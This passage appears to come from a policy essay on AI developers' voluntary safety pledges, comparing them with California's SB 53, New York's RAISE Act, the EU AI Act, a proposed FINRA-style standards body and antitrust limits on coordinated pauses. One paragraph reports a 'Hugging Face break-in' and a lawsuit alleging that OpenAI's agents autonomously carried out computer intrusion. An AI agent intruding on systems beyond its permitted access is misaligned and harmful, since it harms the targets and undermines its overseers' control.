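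The promise of outside testing is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows no outside testing could say that it was continuing its existing practice. The signatories also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format. This would make it much easier to compare rivals, but the text sets no deadline and does not define what is sensitive.

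This agreement gives governments a larger role than the American accord does. Signatories commit to following safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. A developer operating in a country without such standards therefore has nothing to follow. The agreement provides no penalty of its own and, like the American accord, does not make one signatory's duties depend on another's.

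Mistral could sign the agreement without first keeping an earlier promise, which shows how little a company's record matters for membership. The agreement cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork. Mistral had signed those too, and there is still no public sign of the safety framework it promised to publish by February 2025. A simple rule that members must have met their earlier commitments would not have burdened Anthropic or OpenAI, and it would have kept out a signatory in open breach or given it a reason to publish.

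Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both agreements. Microsoft signed only the one in Paris, and Google and Meta signed only the one in Washington. A third set of promises, the Dumfries House Principles, appeared in December. The Ditchley Foundation drafted them after King Charles invited developers to a meeting in Scotland. LaCasse reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signed the ten principles, and that it is unclear whether the principles are binding. They include making AI "safe, honest and transparent by design", which is so broad that rivals would struggle to agree on what counted as a breach.

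### A standards body with the power to exclude

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). By September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

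FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American brokerage firms and inspects them. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm. Expulsion is a serious threat because US law generally requires brokers that deal with the public to be members. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and can review its penalties, which limits the industry's ability to treat its own members leniently.

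If AI developers copied only the private half of this arrangement, they would have an organisation that could test models but not stop a company from leaving after a bad result. An expelled developer could keep selling its models. Expulsion would have the force it has in finance only if Congress required membership for selling the most capable models, or if large customers insisted on it. Hassabis's comparison is therefore most useful as an argument for a law that gives a private body authority.

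Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves. They also need standards to measure against, a way to tell outsiders about failed tests, and a duty for companies to fix what the testers find. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives that OpenAI supports, would require every covered developer to embed outside evaluators in its work, including developers that would never volunteer. A law would still have to settle what happens after a bad result.

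### Laws that hold developers to their own frameworks

Three laws cover developers whether or not they have signed a pledge, although New York's does not take effect until January 2027:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Main targets | Developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same companies | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models sold in the EU |
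| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models | Similar | Assess and reduce severe risks, protect the model |
| Reporting incidents | Normally within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |

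SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, bans materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, and protects employees who report dangers. Each developer still decides most of what its framework requires. New York's legislature originally passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

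The fines in California and Europe differ far more than the duties. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which is about 26 minutes of revenue for a developer earning $20 billion a year, roughly what Anthropic was earning in early 2026. The European maximum for the same developer is $600 million. Suppose that skipping a safeguard lets this developer release a model two weeks early, and that the early release brings in an extra 1% of two weeks' revenue, or about $8 million. California's fine would not make that unprofitable even if the state caught every violation. The maximum European fine would make it unprofitable if the developer expected more than about a 1.3% chance of paying it in full.

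This comparison leaves out some consequences of a violation. A company that lost such a case in California would also have to explain it to customers and to investors in a public offering, and several violations could bring several fines. Still, because the penalty is so small, California's law relies mainly on developers caring about being publicly found to have broken it.

The first obvious test of SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect, when the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's disputed release of GPT-5.3-Codex had also violated it. No public record shows a fine over the release. OpenAI defended itself by pointing to its own unclear drafting. If the law allows that defense, companies have a reason to keep their wording unclear.

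The Hugging Face break-in has led to more forceful action, though mostly under other laws. California's lawsuit against OpenAI mainly alleges misleading statements and public nuisance. Duball reports that OpenAI also faces a class action accusing it of violating a state law against computer intrusion. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI is liable even if its agents acted autonomously. These cases could cost OpenAI much more than SB 53's maximum fine, but developers cannot predict what a court will decide, so lawsuits deter them less reliably than a clear rule would.

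In Europe, a developer must meet the legal duties whether or not it signs the code of practice. Signing gives it a recognised way to show compliance, and the Commission can take its commitments under the code into account when setting a fine. Meta refused to sign, so it must show compliance in some other way. The Commission has had the power to fine these developers only since 2 August 2026, so the lack of a well-known case is not yet much evidence of how strict it will be.

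The European arrangement also differs in what rivals can see. Signatories of the code give their frameworks to the AI Office but have to publish only summaries, and only when publication is needed to manage the risk. If the regulator settles a breach in private, other developers won't learn that the defector faced consequences and may keep assuming that defection has none.

### Promising less in order to owe less

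A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises makes strict promises riskier. Suppose two developers take the same precautions, but one promises them in precise terms and the other publishes only that it "may consider" them. If both later skip a test, the attorney general has a much stronger case against the first. The law would then punish the more open company, and both would learn to write vague promises.

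SB 53 partly limits this problem by requiring frameworks to cover certain subjects, such as thresholds for catastrophic risk, the security of model weights and the use of outside evaluators. But a company can choose high thresholds and cautious wording. It can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, which is easier under the law than secretly breaking the framework.

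Anthropic, like OpenAI, now keeps a separate document for its legal duties. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. Separate documents let a company keep making ambitious promises without turning each one into a legal duty. The most ambitious promises may therefore be the hardest to enforce, though California could still argue that a company had misled the public about them.

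The retreat from pause commitments is unlikely to have started with SB 53. Anthropic dropped its own commitment 54 days after the law took effect, but Holden Karnofsky had begun pushing for that change in February 2025, seven months before California's governor signed the bill. Anthropic's separate compliance document also gave it another way to limit its legal exposure. The law may still have affected the final wording or timing of the change.

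Lawmakers can reduce companies' incentive to promise less by setting minimum requirements that apply whatever a company promises. The EU, for example, requires companies to assess and reduce severe risks even if their own frameworks are vague. But regulators must then judge what counts as enough, which is harder than checking whether a company did what it wrote down.

### Calls to slow down together

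In September 2026, shortly after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity, several leaders of AI companies said that development needed to slow down. They included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In July, 1,386 employees had already signed a statement that sought mutual restraint among developers rather than a sacrifice by one.

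In his plan, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, with offices, badges and laptops, regardless of what its rivals did. Altman said that OpenAI would follow. The plan also included limits on the pace of progress, but these would require coordination among the leading developers, with help from the US and other democratic governments.

The order makes sense for a developer that would slow down only if others did. Evaluators inside each company could report whether it was keeping to an agreed pace, and a promise to match rivals' restraint is hard to act on without such reports. Altman's quick reply is also a small example of one developer's commitment leading another to make the same one, the reverse of unravelling. But agreeing on social media takes little effort, and the agreement's value depends on what the evaluators are allowed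 to see and whether they can tell anyone outside the company.

Nobody has turned the calls into a conditional promise with exact terms. Such a promise would have to name the developers who must take part, define the activity they would limit, and specify who could declare that one of them had broken it. The Joint Commitment, which the companies signed two weeks after these calls, does not limit the speed of development.

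The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases offers a model for the first of these terms. It came into force only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that together had produced at least 55% of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Countries could therefore ratify early without being bound until enough others had joined. A pause agreement could similarly take effect once developers with most of the world's AI computing power had signed.

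The number of developers that must join before an agreement takes effect matters a great deal. If six developers each had an independent 90% chance of joining, an agreement that required all six would take effect 53% of the time, while one that required at least five would do so 89% of the time. But the second agreement would sometimes leave out one developer, probably one of those least willing to slow down, which would be free to race while the others held back.

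Employees can't make such an agreement for their employers. They can make defection more damaging to an employer by resigning or refusing to work on a model, and losing many researchers to a more careful competitor would set a company back. Signing a statement doesn't commit anyone to do this, so a promise in advance to leave a company that broke a mutual pause would be a stronger signal.

Developers, however, have financial reasons not to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading towards potentially record-breaking stock market listings, although OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Each would find it hard to tell new shareholders that it had agreed to grow more slowly, particularly if it could not promise that rivals would do the same.

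### What antitrust law allows

AI developers that agree with competitors to delay their models can break the law even if their motive is safety. The US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat an agreement among competitors to limit output as one of the clearest violations. A company can be fined $100 million, sometimes more, and those it harmed can sue for three times their losses. A $100 million fine is a hundred times what California could fine a developer for breaking a promise to delay its models unilaterally.

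In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected the defence that competition is dangerous when it ruled against an association of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The association argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and unsafe structures. The court held that this argument was an attack on the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition serves the public. Developers who agreed not to release models before a certain date would face much the same objection.

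There are good reasons for this suspicion. In 1969, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution-control equipment, an arrangement the companies had presented as cooperation on a public problem. They settled without admitting guilt. An agreement among AI companies could likewise protect the leaders from newer competitors or slow the development of better safeguards.

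Much of the cooperation that developers have discussed carries less antitrust risk than an agreement to limit progress. Each company can hire evaluators or pause on its own, as OpenAI did in August. Courts usually weigh the benefits of common safety tests against the harm to competition instead of condemning the tests outright. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety. That is true of most safeguards but doubtful for the limits on progress that Amodei wants, which is why his plan involves governments.

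The law also limits how developers can punish a defector. A company may stop sharing information with a rival that broke its commitments, but if several companies agree to do so together, or jointly refuse to rent the rival computing power, they may be organising an illegal boycott. The New York Stock Exchange lost a case of this kind in 1963, after it ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to a dealer without telling him why or letting him respond. The Supreme Court accepted that an exchange could discipline people, but only through a fair procedure. An AI standards body would also need a fair procedure, and preferably a law authorising its penalties.

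The Super Intelligence Force could help clarify what antitrust law allows. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, helps lead it. His presence at meetings may reassure companies that discuss common standards, but it does not give them immunity, since the Justice Department, the states and private plaintiffs can also bring cases. Only Congress could grant a general exemption.

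### Non-members and foreign rivals

Every agreement so far is missing at least one important developer. The American accord lacks Microsoft and Amazon, the Paris Call lacks Google and Meta, and neither includes a leading Chinese developer. Knowing that every signatory has kept its word does little to reassure a developer that fears losing ground to a company that hasn't signed.

The EU AI Act and California's law both cover some developers that made no voluntary commitments. The EU AI Act applies to any provider that sells a covered model in Europe, wherever it is based, so a Chinese or American company can avoid it only by giving up that market. But neither law can do much about a company that sells its models only in other markets, or about copies of a model whose weights are already public.

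How much an outsider matters depends on how far it trails the leaders and how long the members pause. If the best non-member is six months behind and the members pause for two months, they will still be about four months ahead when they resume, assuming the outsider does not speed up. A year-long pause would put them behind. Short delays for testing could therefore work without China's participation, but a long halt probably could not.

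Amodei proposes approaching rival governments in stages. He considers a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as building biological weapons, the most feasible. Joint testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on models that improve themselves harder still. He compares the speed limit to treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other. The comparison is imperfect because inspectors could count missile launchers, but a training run looks much like any other use of a data centre.

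Musk suggested a more direct check, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies would test each other's models before release. Competitors have the skill to find a dangerous flaw and a strong motive to report it. But they also have a motive to exaggerate flaws, or to use the tests to learn how capable a rival's next model is, so an independent referee would have to settle disputes and keep the results from the testers' product teams.

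### Self-regulation or law

The Joint Commitment's signatories moved quickly, going from an idea to a signed text in about a week. In California, SB 53 took effect 15 months after the governor vetoed an earlier, stricter bill. But in moving so fast, the companies left out dates and penalties. Setting the dates took another nine weeks, and there are still no penalties.

Supporters also cite developers' expertise. Trump told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into these models because they were so complex. Such complexity is a good reason to let developers help design the tests, but a weaker reason to let them decide what happens when a model fails. FINRA partly separates these roles, because the industry supplies much of the knowledge and a public agency supervises the result.

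Flexibility is the best argument for voluntary rules in a field that changes so fast. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made the proposals in an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete, whereas a company can rewrite its policy in weeks. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves questions open. A developer that is free to update a rule can also weaken it, however, and its rivals cannot always tell whether a change is meant to keep the rule current or to weaken it.

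Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race can reduce the risks, because the American people, rather than the companies, suffer most of the harm from developers' unsafe decisions. Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in, while its executives were asking for faster testing. An internal team like the one in the Joint Commitment can warn such executives, but its members work for them.

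External audits partly address this objection. They seem to have helped factories with environmental certificates follow pollution rules, even though certification was also voluntary. The American accord may therefore improve safety somewhat without any penalty, if auditors find problems that companies are willing to fix. It offers less protection when a company knows about a problem and expects to profit by ignoring it, which is when fines or the threat of losing access to a market matter most.

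According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories agreed that it may eventually make sense to write the accord's measures into laws or regulations, and Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". The task force has until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that its 120 days began when it adopted its charter on 15 October. Trump still opposes federal legislation. The White House had also described the 2023 commitments as a bridge to government action, but more than three years later Congress has not passed a law to replace them.
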